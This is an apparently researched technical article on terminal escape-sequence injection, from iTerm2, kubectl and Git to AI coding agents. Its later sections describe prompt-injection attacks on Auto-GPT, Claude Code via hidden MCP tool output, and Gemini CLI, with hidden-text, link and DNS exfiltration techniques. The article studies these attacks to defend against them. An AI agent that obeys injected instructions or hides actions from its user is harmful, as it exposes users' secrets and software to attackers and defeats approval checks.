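| April 20 | iTerm2 builds stable version 3.6.10 | 21 |

For the last three days of that period, a working exploit was public and ordinary users had no stable release with the fix. A reader commenting on Calif's post called the timing "hard to defend" and thought the firm should either have waited for the release or explained why it could not. According to the reply on Calif's site, the patch had described the abuse as "hypothetical", the post was meant to show that it was real, and iTerm2's author had agreed to a release after the post appeared. This is consistent with a statement quoted on Hacker News that the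 author at first did not think the flaw severe enough for an immediate release.

The word "hypothetical" also found its way into the official CVE description, which is odd for a flaw with a published exploit.

Calif's decision probably shortened the wait, but it also gave the method to people who would never have worked it out from the source code. Several commenters on Hacker News thought that was the greater harm. Others replied that the information was already public, because anyone watching iTerm2's public repository could have read the fix on March 31 and asked what it was for.

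### What Codex found, and what the patch gave away

That second argument is stronger than it would have been a few years ago, because AI models can now do much of the reading. OpenAI's Codex found the original bug during a project in which Calif partnered with OpenAI. The bug was one of a series that Calif published in April as "MAD Bugs". The previous post covered flaws that AI had found in the text editors Vim and Emacs, where an apparently harmless action could also run code.

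A model that can read a lot of source code is well suited to finding a bug like this. Each step in the chain was a normal part of SSH integration, and the fault appears only when someone follows a message from the display code through the conductor's routine and back to the PTY, then checks which program receives it there. A tool that looks for crashes might never detect the bug, because nothing crashes.

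Once the fix was public, the researchers rebuilt the exploit using only the patch. Nguyen writes that the second exploit works very similarly to the first. Calif published the prompts, so readers can check what the model contributed. The people writing the prompts knew that this patch closed a serious hole and could recognise a correct answer, so the test wasn't blind. An attacker would first have to pick the right change out of many. Some commenters thought this a small obstacle, because a well-funded group could have a model examine every change to every program it cares about. One expected the time between a public fix and the first attacks to shrink to hours or minutes.

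If that is right, the twenty days before the stable release were the more serious exposure, and Calif's post only increased the number of people who could exploit the flaw during the three days that followed. The remedy is to publish a security fix and a release containing it at nearly the same time. One commenter described an older custom of giving patched versions to distributors and users privately before the change appears in the public source, which is awkward for a project developed in the open. It is also a lot to ask of George Nachman, who has maintained iTerm2 alone in his spare time for about fifteen years.

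### The image flaw of November

The second flaw was in iTerm2's support for the Kitty image protocol, which originated with the kitty emulator and lets programs draw pictures in a terminal. Kitty's *Terminal graphics protocol* lists among its design goals taking shortcuts when the program and the emulator are on the same computer. For example, the program can name an image file for the emulator to open instead of sending the picture through the PTY.

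If the emulator can't open the file, it sends back an error. *iTerm2 Arbitrary Command Execution via Kitty Image Protocol APC Response Injection* (ii4gsp, 2026) reports that this error included text from the file path the sender had supplied, with any newlines intact. iTerm2 wrote the error to the PTY. If the shell was waiting for input there, it treated each newline as the end of a command, so an attacker could put a command in the path and the shell would run it.

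An earlier check might have stopped the message. iTerm2 checks whether the terminal is trusted before acting on an OSC sequence, but it had no such check for APC sequences, which the image protocol uses. For those, it checked only whether it was in its tmux mode and whether the message was marked as an image command. It let through any image command that arrived outside that mode, whatever the source.

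The attack did not need a second file. ii4gsp reports that it worked every time on a default installation, in bash, Zsh and fish, and that the hostile sequence was not visible in the output of `cat`. This makes the flaw the more dangerous of the two. A single feature produced the full echoback, whereas iTerm2's 2024 title flaw needed a second feature to supply the newline.

The affected versions run from 3.6.1 to 3.7.8. They include 3.6.10, so users who updated in April to fix the first vulnerability still had the second. iTerm2 (2026) dates version 3.7.4 to October 8, so the fixed version, 3.7.9, came out after that. ii4gsp's post of November 21 names 3.7.9 as the fix, so its readers had an update to install, unlike Calif's readers in April. No further iTerm2 advisory seems to have appeared by early December.

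### Two different faults

Both flaws ended with iTerm2 writing to a shell that should not have been listening, but fixing one would not have fixed the other.

| | April (CVE-2026-41253) | November |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | SSH integration | Kitty image protocol |
| Sequences in the hostile text | DCS and OSC | APC |
| Main fault | iTerm2 mistook displayed text for a real conductor | No trust check, and newlines left in an error reply |
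| What reached the shell | iTerm2's own encoded requests | An error containing the attacker's text |
| Other file needed | A program at a matching path | None |
| Fixed in | 3.6.10 | 3.7.9 |

The April flaw arose because iTerm2 failed to establish who had sent a message. Removing newlines or other control characters from the attacker's text would not have prevented it, because iTerm2 composed the dangerous lines itself and sent them to the wrong recipient. The emulator must confirm that it started a session before it accepts replies from one. VPN Central reports that the release notes for 3.6.10 describe hardening the exchanges that open and close a conductor session, which is consistent with this explanation.

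In November, the sender's identity also mattered, but the content of the reply was at fault as well. If iTerm2 had replaced the newlines in the error, the reply would have been a limited echoback, and the user would still have had to press Enter. Refusing the image command from an untrusted source would have prevented any reply. Replacing newlines is the fix xterm needed in 2008, but it is not always enough, because another feature can sometimes supply the missing newline, as kitty's developers had found.

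Both cases were logic errors, not memory corruption. A commenter on Hacker News observed that rewriting a terminal in a safer language such as Rust would not remove bugs of this type.

### When an agent's work exposes its user

Either flaw could affect the user of an AI agent if raw text from outside reached a vulnerable iTerm2 window. Most obviously, this could happen if the agent ran in that window and copied command output to the screen unchanged. If it then read a file from a downloaded project, or connected to a server that prints a greeting, iTerm2 would act on any escape sequences in the text.

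Running the agent on another machine doesn't necessarily help, because a user who watches it over SSH still sees its output through iTerm2. The danger also continues after the agent's session ends, because the user may display a saved log a week later.

The user is not exposed when the output goes only to the model through a pipe, or when the agent redraws the screen from a snapshot and prints no raw output elsewhere. People using another emulator were safe from these two flaws, but not from any flaws in that emulator.

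Anything iTerm2 wrote while an agent was running would reach the agent first, and the shell would get only what the agent left unread when it exited. This makes an attack through a running agent less reliable than one through `cat`, after which the shell returns to its prompt almost immediately.

On the other hand, coding agents make April's second condition easier to meet. A user typically starts the agent from a project's top directory, and if the project came from a stranger, the stranger chose its file names. Git also records which files are executable.

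One Hacker News commenter suggested that a hostile file might now only need to contain an instruction for an agent to disregard its previous instructions. Prompt injection is simpler than the iTerm2 attack if the agent can run any command without asking. But the model may not follow the injected text, and the agent's sandbox or approval prompt may stop the resulting command. These obstacles don't apply to a command that iTerm2 writes to the user's shell, because it runs outside the agent with the user's own permissions.

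iTerm2 has an advanced setting that disables potentially insecure escape sequences, which David Leadbeater recommended as a workaround for the title flaw in 2024. It also turns off shell integration and some other features, and it would be unwise to assume that it covers flaws nobody knew about then. Updating is the dependable fix for users. The developers of an agent can't count on that, since they don't know which emulator or version will display their program's output.

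## kubectl and Git: who should filter untrusted output

Ordinary command-line tools can print a stranger's text on the screen even if the user never runs `cat` on a stranger's file. `kubectl` prints text written by other users of a computer cluster, and Git prints messages from whatever server it contacts. Developers and their coding agents use both tools every day. Both used to pass control characters straight to the terminal. Git's developers argued for more than a year about whether Git was responsible for the problem.

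### kubectl: text from other users of a cluster

Kubernetes runs software across a group of machines, called a cluster, and administrators use kubectl to inspect and control the cluster. The cluster keeps a record, called an object, of each thing in it. Some fields of an object have a strict format, while others hold free text. For example, an Event is an object that reports something that happened in the cluster, and it includes a free-text message for people to read.

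According to Red Hat, kubectl did not neutralize control sequences in the data it printed, including free-text fields such as those in Events (CVE-2021-25743). Anyone who could write to such a field could insert an escape sequence, and the terminal would execute it when someone displayed the object. A sequence that erased a line could hide a warning from an administrator.

Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2021-25743 k8s.io/kubernetes* (2022) describes an attack over the network that needs only a low-privilege account and some action by a victim. This fits a shared cluster, where many people have limited accounts and one of them can send hostile text to the few administrators who can change everything.

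The flaw became public on May 2, 2021, according to MITRE's *ANSI escape characters in kubectl output are not being filtered* (2021), but the CVE entry did not appear until January 2022. Fluid Attacks lists every version before 1.26.0-alpha.3 as affected. The first stable release with the fix, Kubernetes 1.26, came out in December 2022, about nineteen months after the flaw became public. Red Hat's bug report calls the fix "partial".

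Later advice varied. Rapid7's *Kubernetes* (2022) recommends upgrading to 1.18.1, which can't be right if all versions before 1.26 are affected. Debian's *CVE-2021-25743* lists 1.31.4 as the first fixed version in its development branch. Debian issued no separate security advisory because it considered the issue minor.

### mmctl: the same weakness with a much higher score

Mattermost is a chat server for teams, and mmctl is its command-line administration tool. An mmctl command that reports on users' posts printed their text without sanitizing it. A user could therefore write a chat message that manipulated the administrator's screen, showed a fake prompt or replaced the clipboard's contents. OSV's *CVE-2026-3108* (2026) dates the disclosure to March 26, 2026, and lists four affected release lines, the newest up to version 11.4.0. GCVE (2026) records no known exploitation.

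OSV scores the Git flaw 8.0 out of 10, while Fluid Attacks rates the kubectl flaw as low. Yet the two attacks have the same requirements under CVSS 3.1.

| CVSS 3.1 factor | kubectl | mmctl |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Over the network, low-privilege account | Over the network, low-privilege account |
| Complexity of the attack | High | High |
| Action by the victim | Required | Required |
| Effect on confidentiality | None | High |
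| Effect on integrity | Low | High |
| Effect on availability | None | High |
| Resulting score | 3.0 | 8.0 |

The scores differ only because the scorers made different assumptions about what would happen after the text reached a terminal. The lower score is reasonable if the terminal only moves the cursor and erases lines, and the higher score is reasonable if it has a flaw like those in iTerm2. Fluid Attacks also gives kubectl a CVSS 4.0 rating, which scores damage to other systems separately and lists the possible damage to their confidentiality, integrity and availability as high.

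### Git: messages from the server

Git keeps the history of a software project and copies, or "clones", projects from servers. During a clone, the server can send progress reports and error messages through what Git calls the sideband channel. Git keeps these messages apart from the project's files but prints them in the same terminal as its own output. Only the prefix "remote:" identifies them as coming from the server.

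Before the fix for CVE-2024-52005, Git printed the server's control characters. A malicious server could therefore overwrite the prefix to make its message look like one from Git, or imitate a Git prompt. MITRE's *CVE-2024-52005* advises people who can't upgrade to avoid recursive clones from untrusted sources. An agent setting up a project may well run a recursive clone, which also fetches other projects that the first one names, possibly from servers the user has never heard of.

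MITRE's entry also told users to update as soon as possible, although the main version of Git had no released fix at the time. Schindelin (2025) explains why in *Sanitize sideband channel messages*. The private security list had received the report and proposed fixes in early November 2024, but all reviewers except one wanted to keep the fixes out of the January 14, 2025, security release because they might break existing uses. Git for Windows, which Johannes Schindelin maintains, included them anyway.

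The severity of this flaw was also disputed. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-52005* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates it high. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-52005* rates it moderate because it mainly affects informational messages. Schindelin had rated it high, but two security researchers he consulted separately rated it moderate, though both thought Git should fix it.

### Three positions on who is responsible

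Schindelin's patch replaced control characters in the server's messages with visible text, so that an escape character appeared as `^[`. It let tabs, line feeds and colour sequences through, and users could turn the protection off. Public debate about the patch began the same day.

brian m. carlson, a long-time Git contributor, argued that the terminal was the right place for a fix, much as Moore had in 2003. His best reason was coverage. The same text can reach a terminal through `cat`, through the download tool `curl` or through an SSH login, and a patch to Git helps with none of these. A fix in the emulator protects the user from all of them at once.

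This is a good argument about text that ends up in the shell's input, but carlson and another reviewer, Phillip Wood, thought emulators had already dealt with that problem. carlson believed, though he said he might be wrong, that only title reporting could cause it and that all major emulators had disabled that feature. However, Ghostty had shipped with title reporting enabled nineteen days earlier, and the kitty and iTerm2 flaws of 2026 involved other features. Emulators should fix such flaws, but neither Git nor kubectl can assume that they have.

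The argument is much weaker for deception, which doesn't require a flaw in the terminal. Schindelin thought it "overly optimistic" to expect emulators to distinguish the control characters Git meant to send from those it passed on. Only Git has that information, which is the best reason for each program to encode what it prints. Schindelin also pointed out that the archiving tool `tar` already sanitizes its output.

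kubectl is the easy case for this view. It takes text from a known field and puts it into its own output, so it can tell exactly which characters came from somebody else. It is hard to think of a good reason for an Event to move an administrator's cursor.

Filtering is harder to add to Git because people already relied on the unfiltered channel. Many organizations run scripts on their Git servers, called hooks, that check code as it arrives. Some print errors in colour. Others run build tools such as Rust's Cargo, whose output includes progress bars and links. Having helped to troubleshoot such hooks, carlson agreed that filtering would have been a nice feature at the start, but thought it was too late for an incompatible change. He was not satisfied with an option to turn filtering off, since organizations would still have to work out what had broken and change the setting everywhere.

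He also found a gap in Schindelin's patch. In December 2025 he built Git with the patch and connected over SSH to his own server, which sent a harmless instruction to change the text colour. The colour changed because the message arrived through the SSH program's error output and never passed through Git's filter. carlson thought that protecting HTTPS connections alone would give a "false sense of security". Schindelin replied that the patch was only about the sideband over HTTPS, and that an incomplete layer of protection was still worth having. Both have a point, because a program can sanitize only the text that passes through it, but it should still sanitize that text.

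The third position is that raw output isn't a vulnerability. carlson noted that CWE-150, which Schindelin had cited, describes a type of weakness and not a particular vulnerability. Junio Hamano, who maintains Git, argued in the same discussion that a malicious server could tell users in plain words to paste a dangerous command into another window, and that some would do it even with "remote:" in front of the message.

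That is probably true, but a plain message still carries its label, so a careful reader can be suspicious of it. If an attacker overwrites the label, the reader loses that chance. Hamano's argument hardly applies to kubectl, because an attacker who hides an Event doesn't have to persuade anyone to do anything.

Wood took a position between the two camps. He wanted emulators to fix flaws that put text into the shell's input, and Git to stop a remote server from passing off its messages as local ones. This division of responsibility fits the evidence best, although filtering by programs is a useful second defence against input flaws.

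### How Git settled the question

Some Linux distributions patched Git before the Git project had decided whether to filter. Ondřej Pohořelský of Red Hat wrote in *sideband* (2026), a later part of the mailing-list discussion, that Fedora, CentOS and Red Hat Enterprise Linux had carried Schindelin's patches for at least half a year. He had changed them so that the protection was off by default, as it is in AlmaLinux's copy of the patch. For a while, the same hostile message could therefore be harmless in Git for Windows and effective on Linux.

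Schindelin objected to protection that depended on users reading the release notes and changing a setting. He thought a security fix needed a safe default. But in February 2026 he offered a compromise in *Sanitize sideband channel messages*, proposing to delay that default until Git 3.0 (Schindelin, 2026).

The delay turned out to be unnecessary. Hamano first worried that people whose sequences the filter didn't recognise would switch it off altogether (Hamano, 2026, *Sanitize sideband channel messages*), but a month later suggested putting the strict version into Git's trial branch to "see who screams" (Hamano, 2026, *Sanitizing sideband output*). It went in on March 13, and by May 11 it had been there long enough for Hamano to move it to the main branch without the delay (Hamano, 2026, *What's cooking in git.git (May 2026, #02)*). Git 2.55.0, announced on June 29, disables most control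 sequences from remote servers by default but still allows colours (Hamano, 2026, *Git v2.55.0*).

This was almost twenty months after the first report. The trial also tested carlson's prediction of widespread breakage, and any breakage was too limited to make Hamano hold back. Schindelin had said in December 2025 that he hadn't received any complaints about the filter in Git for Windows. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since a user who sees a garbled message may not know whom to tell, but it covers nearly a year of ordinary use.

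Git's documentation now describes separate options for allowing cursor movement, erasing, or everything, and users can set them for particular servers. A company can allow its own server to draw progress bars without allowing every other server to do the same. This addresses Hamano's early complaint that such settings tend to be all or nothing. Git allows colours by default because server hooks use them, and Schindelin thought it highly unlikely that an attacker would need them to hide crucial information.

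### Why a pipe can change the output

A program can check whether its output is going to a terminal, and many programs change what they print accordingly. Git has a setting for highlighting words such as "error" in remote messages, and by default it adds these colours only when writing to a terminal. An agent that runs Git in a PTY therefore gets colours that Git would leave out if the output went through a pipe, because Git detects the PTY as a terminal.

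This check applies only to the colours Git adds itself. In the code that Schindelin's patch changed, Git copied the server's message unchanged when its output went to a pipe. An agent could therefore receive the server's control characters even when Git had added no colours.

| Git's output goes to | Highlighting added by Git | Server's control sequences before the fix | Server's control sequences with the new default |
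|---|---|---|---|
| A terminal or PTY | Yes | All passed on | Only colours passed on |
| A pipe | No | All passed on | Only colours passed on |

Schindelin pointed out that hooks on a server can't tell whether their output will end up in a terminal on the user's computer, so they send colours regardless. carlson replied that some systems other than terminals, such as the automation service GitHub Actions, also interpret escape sequences.

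The check can also remove a protection. GNU `ls` normally replaces or visibly encodes control characters in file names when it writes to a terminal. It leaves them unchanged when it writes to a pipe, which makes sense if another program needs the exact names. But if an agent collects the list through a pipe and prints it on the user's screen, the user gets the raw characters that `ls` would have hidden if they had run it themselves. A developer who tests a command by hand in a terminal may therefore never see the output that the agent has to make safe.

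## Auto-GPT, Terminal DiLLMa and Claude Code: agents that printed raw text

Like `kubectl` and Git, AI agents have printed raw text to the terminal. Besides the output of commands, an agent prints what its model writes, and the model may have just read a stranger's web page. Researchers reported the problem in Auto-GPT in 2023. Tests on a purpose-built program in 2024 and on Claude Code in 2025 showed that a model can produce working escape sequences itself, and that a person and a model can read different things in the same text.

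### A web page that could recolour Auto-GPT's console

Auto-GPT was an experimental open-source agent that ran in a terminal and usually used OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. The user gave it a broad goal, and the model chose commands such as reading a website, writing a file or running Python code. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each command, though the user could approve several in advance. It coloured its messages by type, and according to NVD's *CVE-2023-37275* (2023), some of them were crucial for deciding which commands to allow.

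Positive Security's *Hacking Auto-GPT and escaping its docker container* (2023) describes how a web page could interfere with the colours in Auto-GPT's output. The model replied in JSON, a text format with named fields, which here held its reasoning, plan and next command. JSON strings cannot contain a raw escape character, so they represent it with six printable characters: a backslash, the letter u and a four-digit code. A hostile page could get the model to repeat those six characters. Auto-GPT then decoded the JSON, which turned them into a real escape character, and printed the result as part of the model's "thinking".

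The escape character therefore didn't exist until the last step, so a filter that searched the web page or the model's reply for byte 1B would have found nothing. The filter had to run after the decoding. Running Auto-GPT in a container, as its documentation described, would not have helped either, because the output still appeared in the user's terminal.

For this to work, the model had to repeat text that the attacker wanted repeated, which is a mild form of prompt injection, but it did not have to choose a harmful action. A fake console message would not have run anything by itself. Positive Security was concerned that it could tell the user to authorize the next few commands, at least one of which would have had to be harmful. The firm had separately got the model to propose such commands. After about a day's work on the injected text, Auto-GPT tried to run the attacker's code more than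 90% of the time, which left the user's approval as the remaining obstacle.

The evidence for the fake messages is much weaker. Positive Security published one screenshot, in which part of the model's plan appeared in green. The researchers struggled to get an exact string into the fields that Auto-GPT printed, and they failed to produce a more reliable and extensive version. The project's GitHub advisory, *GHSA-r7f7-qrrv-3fjh*, describes misleading console messages as possible, which is a fair inference from a working colour code. But nobody published a complete fake message or a test of whether users would believe one.

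Auto-GPT could also mislead users without escape sequences, so sanitizing the console output would not have solved the whole problem. The program displayed its planned next steps, and a trusting user might approve several commands based on them, although nothing forced the program to follow the plan. Positive Security's demonstration video relied on this.

Positive Security reported the flaw on June 14, 2023, and the Auto-GPT team confirmed receipt the same day. The project merged a fix on June 27, released it in version 0.4.3 the next day and published its advisories on July 10. The release notes for Auto-GPT 0.4.4 credit the fix to lukas-eu, a first-time contributor. OSV's *CVE-2023-37275* classifies the flaw as CWE-117, the weakness class for unsafe text in logs, which fits because users consulted the console as a record before approving anything.

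### Models that write the escape character themselves

In Auto-GPT, the JSON decoder produced the escape character. In late 2024, Leon Derczynski of NVIDIA reported that many language models can output the character directly, so a program could be exposed by printing a model's reply without decoding it.

Derczynski leads the work on *garak*, a scanner for language models that Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) present as a framework for security testing. The scanner sends a model prompts meant to provoke unsafe output and then checks the replies. *AnsiEscaped*, Mindgard's documentation for its own test, credits the finding to Derczynski and the garak team.

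The documentation for garak describes separate tests for raw and escaped codes. A raw code contains the actual control character, while an escaped code spells it out in printable characters, as JSON does, so it has no effect on a terminal until a program decodes it. A third test searches the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, for tokens that contain an escape sequence. The score is 1 divided by one more than the number of such tokens, so a model with none scores 1 and a model with one scores 0.5. As MITRE noted, a model that scores 1 might still spell out a sequence from smaller tokens.

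AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, has some of the few published success rates. In its 2026 reports, a pass means the model did not produce the code the scanner was looking for.

| Model | Test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 (Moonshot AI) | Raw codes | 52 of 58 | 6 (10%) |
| rnj-1-instruct (Essential AI) | Raw codes | 46 of 58 | 12 (21%) |
| rnj-1-instruct (Essential AI) | Escaped codes | 15 of 51 | 36 (71%) |

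The first row comes from AVID's report on Moonshot's model. With so few tests, the difference between that result and the one AVID reports for Essential AI's model could be chance. The gap between the results for raw and escaped codes is much larger. Essential AI's model failed the escaped-code test more than two thirds of the time, which matters for any program that decodes a reply before printing it, as Auto-GPT did.

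These figures don't measure how often an attack would succeed, because the scanner asks the model for the codes directly. An attacker has to get the request to the model through a file or web page, and the application may filter the reply. Still, a 10% failure rate leaves an agent that reads thousands of pages with little protection, since an attacker can plant the same text in many of them.

### Terminal DiLLMa: characters from the model and from a code tool

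About a week after Derczynski's post, Johann Rehberger published *Terminal DiLLMa* on his security blog, Embrace The Red. He wanted to know what an attacker could do with these characters through prompt injection. He drew his test cases from earlier work by David Leadbeater and by STÖK, a researcher who had studied escape sequences in log files.

Rehberger distinguished two ways for an AI application to produce a control character. The model can generate it in its reply, as Derczynski had found. This worked well in Rehberger's tests, although in demonstrations it sometimes took "a couple of tries". The model can also write a short program and have a code tool run it. The program's text looks ordinary, but its output contains the control character.

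The second way is more reliable because an ordinary interpreter produces the character. Rehberger noticed this in earlier research on Google's Gemini, which could not reliably produce certain rare Unicode characters in its replies but could do so by running code. He used the same approach to make Gemini produce terminal sequences.

Late in his testing he found that models can also read control characters, so an attacker can put them in a file and ask the model to repeat them. Having the model repeat the characters was again more reliable than having it compose them.

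| Origin of the character | What produces it | Would removing escape tokens from the model's vocabulary stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own reply | The model, token by token | Only partly, since smaller tokens may spell it out |
| A code tool | The interpreter that runs the model's program | No |
| Text the model has read | The model, by copying | Only partly, for the same reason |

An application that prints a code tool's output therefore has to treat that output as untrusted, even if the model never emits a control character. Testing the model alone would miss control characters that come from the tool's output.

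Most of the demonstrations used dillma.py, a small Python program that Rehberger wrote himself. It sent a file or web page to a November 2024 preview of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a request, such as to summarise it, and printed the reply. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a file that contained hostile instructions, and the terminal beeped and displayed flashing, coloured text. In another, a web page caused the program to move the cursor and clear the screen.

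A program like this is easy to write, and many developers have probably written one. But Rehberger built his to print replies unfiltered, so the demonstrations show what can happen in such a program, not how many real products had the flaw. He reported no success rates. He also noticed that the preview model seemed more susceptible to very simple prompt injections than the regular GPT-4o, so even a closely related model could have given different results.

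### Which effects depended on the terminal

Each effect also required a terminal emulator that supported the sequence.

| Effect | What Rehberger demonstrated | How it depended on the terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Colours, flashing text, beeps, cursor movement and a cleared screen | Widely available, though support varied |
| Links | A clickable link whose address contained data from the model's context | Apple's Terminal had no clickable links, while VS Code's terminal did but asked before opening one |
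| Clipboard | Text placed on the user's clipboard, ready to be pasted | Most emulators he tested removed the final newline, but some did not |
| DNS lookup | A network request that carried data from the model's context, without a click | It relied on an unusual feature of one emulator |

Any hostile text file can produce the same display effects. The link is more serious because a model can put the user's own data in the link's address, such as the contents of a private file it has just read, whereas the escape sequences in a hostile file are fixed when the file is written. If the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server. Rehberger had seen the same kind of leak in web chat applications that display links and images from a model's reply.

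The DNS lookup needed no click. DNS translates a site's name into a network address, and a computer has to send the name out to look it up. If the attacker controls part of that name's domain and the model has put private data into the name, the lookup sends the data to the attacker. Leadbeater had described the emulator feature behind this in a talk at the DEF CON security conference in 2023. Rehberger's demonstration depended on both that emulator feature and Gemini's code tool.

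Leaking data in this way is a separate harm from the two older ones, deceiving the reader and sending input to the shell. A terminal flaw that seemed minor when the text came from a static file can therefore become more serious when a model writes the text.

The clipboard effect was dangerous mainly if the user later pasted into a shell, and the attacker could not know when or where the user would paste. A newline at the end of the pasted text could submit a command before the user could read it, so removing the newline helped.

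### Claude Code and text that only the model could read

In Rehberger's demonstrations, the escape sequences came from the model's reply. In April 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an agent could also pass them on directly from an outside tool. The firm's *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* describes a test of Claude Code 0.2.76, which did not filter escape sequences from MCP tool descriptions or output.

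A model reads an MCP tool's description to learn what the tool does and when to use it. In the published test, the description was visible and urged the model to call the tool before answering programming questions. The hidden text was in the output the tool returned after a call. Most of that output was a harmless account of the user's computers, but one sentence instructed the model to get Python downloads from an address that stood for an attacker's server.

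An escape sequence before that sentence turned its letters white, and another after it restored the normal colour. The user saw only a gap on a white background, but the model received all the characters as text. When the user asked a relevant question, Claude Code recommended the attacker's server.

The sentence was hidden to stop the user from noticing the instruction and intervening. Hiding it did not make the model more willing to follow it. The model also receives the stray colour codes and could in principle treat them as a warning sign, but in this test it did not.

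Trail of Bits described three other ways to make the displayed text differ from the text the model reads.

| Technique | What the person sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the background colour | An apparent gap | The hidden words and the colour codes |
| Moving the cursor back | Later text in place of the earlier text | Both texts, one after the other |
| Clearing the screen | Only what comes after the clearing | Everything before and after it |
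| A link with a misleading label | The label, which can look like a trustworthy address | The label and the real address |

Matching the background colour is the least reliable of these methods. The test left the background at the terminal's default, which Trail of Bits took to be white in most terminals. The sentence would be visible on the dark background that many programmers prefer. Moving the cursor works with any colour scheme, but the attacker has to guess how many lines the text will fill in a window of unknown width. Clearing the screen avoids that guess, though a sudden blank screen might look suspicious. Trail of Bits suggested that extra blank lines could make it look like ordinary scrolling.

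The post has screenshots only for the hidden sentence. They show that the technique worked at least once on the chosen set-up, but Trail of Bits did not say how many times it tried. It did not test other agents, and said only that other command-line agents could have the same weakness.

An attack on a coding agent could harm more people than its user. The attacker knows that the user is probably a developer, and a hostile dependency or hidden backdoor in a project can spread to everyone who installs the finished software. The damage would come from the model's ordinary work of writing code and recommending packages, and the escape sequence would only hide the instruction.

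A user could still have caught the attack later, for example by asking why Claude Code had chosen an unfamiliar server. Reviewing every change gives a user more chances to notice the attack than relying on the displayed tool output, but the review is harder when the screen doesn't show the reason for a suggestion.

MCP does not close this gap. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that the protocol does not require the approval view to match what the model receives.

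### What has changed in Claude Code

Trail of Bits tested an early version of Claude Code. Anthropic has changed it a great deal since, and several of the changes concern control characters or text that a user cannot fully read.

A Claude Code release from around July 2026 stopped control bytes in a background agent's output from reaching the terminal through the agent view, the screen for keeping track of several agents. Anthropic lists the change as a bug fix. Control bytes could therefore still reach the terminal this way for some time after the Trail of Bits test. An agent's interface prints text in many places, and fixing one doesn't necessarily protect the next one that developers add.

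On October 26, 2026, Anthropic changed the JSON output that other programs can request from Claude Code so that the delete character, C1 controls and Unicode format characters appear as printable codes. This protects someone who displays the JSON itself in a terminal. But a program that decodes the JSON gets the original characters back, so it must sanitize the decoded text before printing it, or it will print raw text as Auto-GPT did.

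Four days later, Claude Code stopped letting users approve an action from its list of recently blocked calls unless they could read the whole call, even if the terminal window was simply too short to show it. This guards against a simpler mismatch, in which nobody has tampered with the text but part of it is off the screen. The same release fixed a setting for clickable links that had turned links on when a user set it to "false".

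None of these entries describes a general filter for MCP descriptions and output, so they don't show how Claude Code now treats the text in the Trail of Bits test. The problem also affected OpenClaw, a comparable tool from a different developer. OpenClaw failed to strip cursor-moving sequences from tool metadata, which could alter its approval prompts, according to CVE Reports' *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7* (2026).

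Agents also have legitimate reasons to send escape sequences. Claude Code lets users set up hooks, scripts that run at certain points in a session, and a hook may need to ring the terminal's bell or change the window title. claudekit, a site that follows Claude Code's releases, reports that version 2.1.141 gave hooks a separate field for such sequences. The field was meant to make them work in the background, where a hook has no terminal of its own. It also improves security by letting the agent distinguish a sequence that a hook meant to send from one that happened to be in its output. Git's developers had found it difficult to tell the two apart once both were in the same stream.

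Some differences between what the user sees and what the model reads are deliberate. In October 2026 Claude Code began letting extensions draw text in the prompt box that never becomes part of the submitted prompt. In November it began showing the model only the start and end of very long commands in background notifications, to save space. An approval view needs stricter treatment because the user relies on it to decide what the agent may do.

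### A link in Claude HUD

A small flaw in Claude HUD, a plugin for Claude Code, was published in May 2026 and could be exploited without involving a model. *CVE-2026-47090* on releasealert.dev says the plugin displays information such as running agents, active tools and how much of the model's context is in use. It also displayed clickable links, which it built from the name of the current directory and the web address of the current Git branch.

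A link sequence contains an address followed by a terminator. VulnCheck's *Claude HUD 0.0.12 Terminal Injection via OSC 8 Hyperlinks* explains that the plugin inserted the directory name and branch address into such links without removing control characters. If either value contained a terminator, the address ended early and the terminal treated the rest as new text or instructions. An attacker could use this to change colours, display a fake prompt or write to the clipboard. A link could also take a user who clicked it to the attacker's server.

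The directory name might come straight from a project the user had downloaded, so neither defences against prompt injection nor a filter on the model's replies would have helped. The plugin had to sanitize each value before building the link, because removing all escape sequences afterwards would also have removed the link.

Katriel Moses found the flaw, which affected versions up to 0.0.12, and the developers fixed it in the source code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47090* (2026) lists CVSS scores of 2.4 (low) under version 4.0 and 4.6 (medium) under version 3. In its rating, VulnCheck assumes that an attacker needs local access and some action by the user, and that the damage to other systems is limited. That seems reasonable for a fake prompt or an unwanted link, but as with kubectl and mmctl, the real severity depends on the terminal.

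## Gemini CLI and OpenClaw: when the screen did not show the real action

An approval prompt works only if the action on the screen, the action the person's answer covers, and the action the agent carries out are the same. If they differ, the person has agreed to something they never considered.

Escape sequences can make the screen show something different from what an agent runs. An agent can also cause this mismatch without them if it shows only part of a command, applies an approval too broadly, or runs something other than what it displayed. Google's Gemini CLI had the first two of these faults in 2025. OpenClaw had several approval flaws in early 2026, one of which involved escape sequences.

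### Gemini CLI: the end of a long command out of sight

Google released Gemini CLI on June 25, 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that a stranger's project could make the tool run malicious commands without the user noticing.

Gemini CLI asked for permission before it ran a shell command. The user could allow a command for the rest of the session to avoid being asked again. A single line can tell a shell to run several commands, but Gemini CLI checked only the first against the list of allowed commands. Permission for a harmless text search could therefore cover an unrelated command on the same line.

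Gemini CLI also displayed every command it ran, including those the user had allowed in advance. A user who saw the extra command would probably have recognised it as malicious, though only after it had run. But Tracebit found that the interface could leave out the end of a command that contained a very long stretch of blank space. Blank space is normal in a shell command and is not an escape sequence, so a filter for escape sequences would have let it through.

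Tracebit began the attack with prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model inside the full text of a common software licence, in a file that agents usually read first. An experienced developer recognises the licence after a few words and stops reading, while the model processes all of it. In the demonstration, the user asked about the project and allowed a search. After these two inputs, Gemini CLI sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server, and nothing on the screen showed this.

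Tracebit called the method reliable but gave no success rate. The attack failed if the user allowed the search only once rather than for the whole session. Many users would probably have allowed it for the whole session, since a first search often finds nothing useful.

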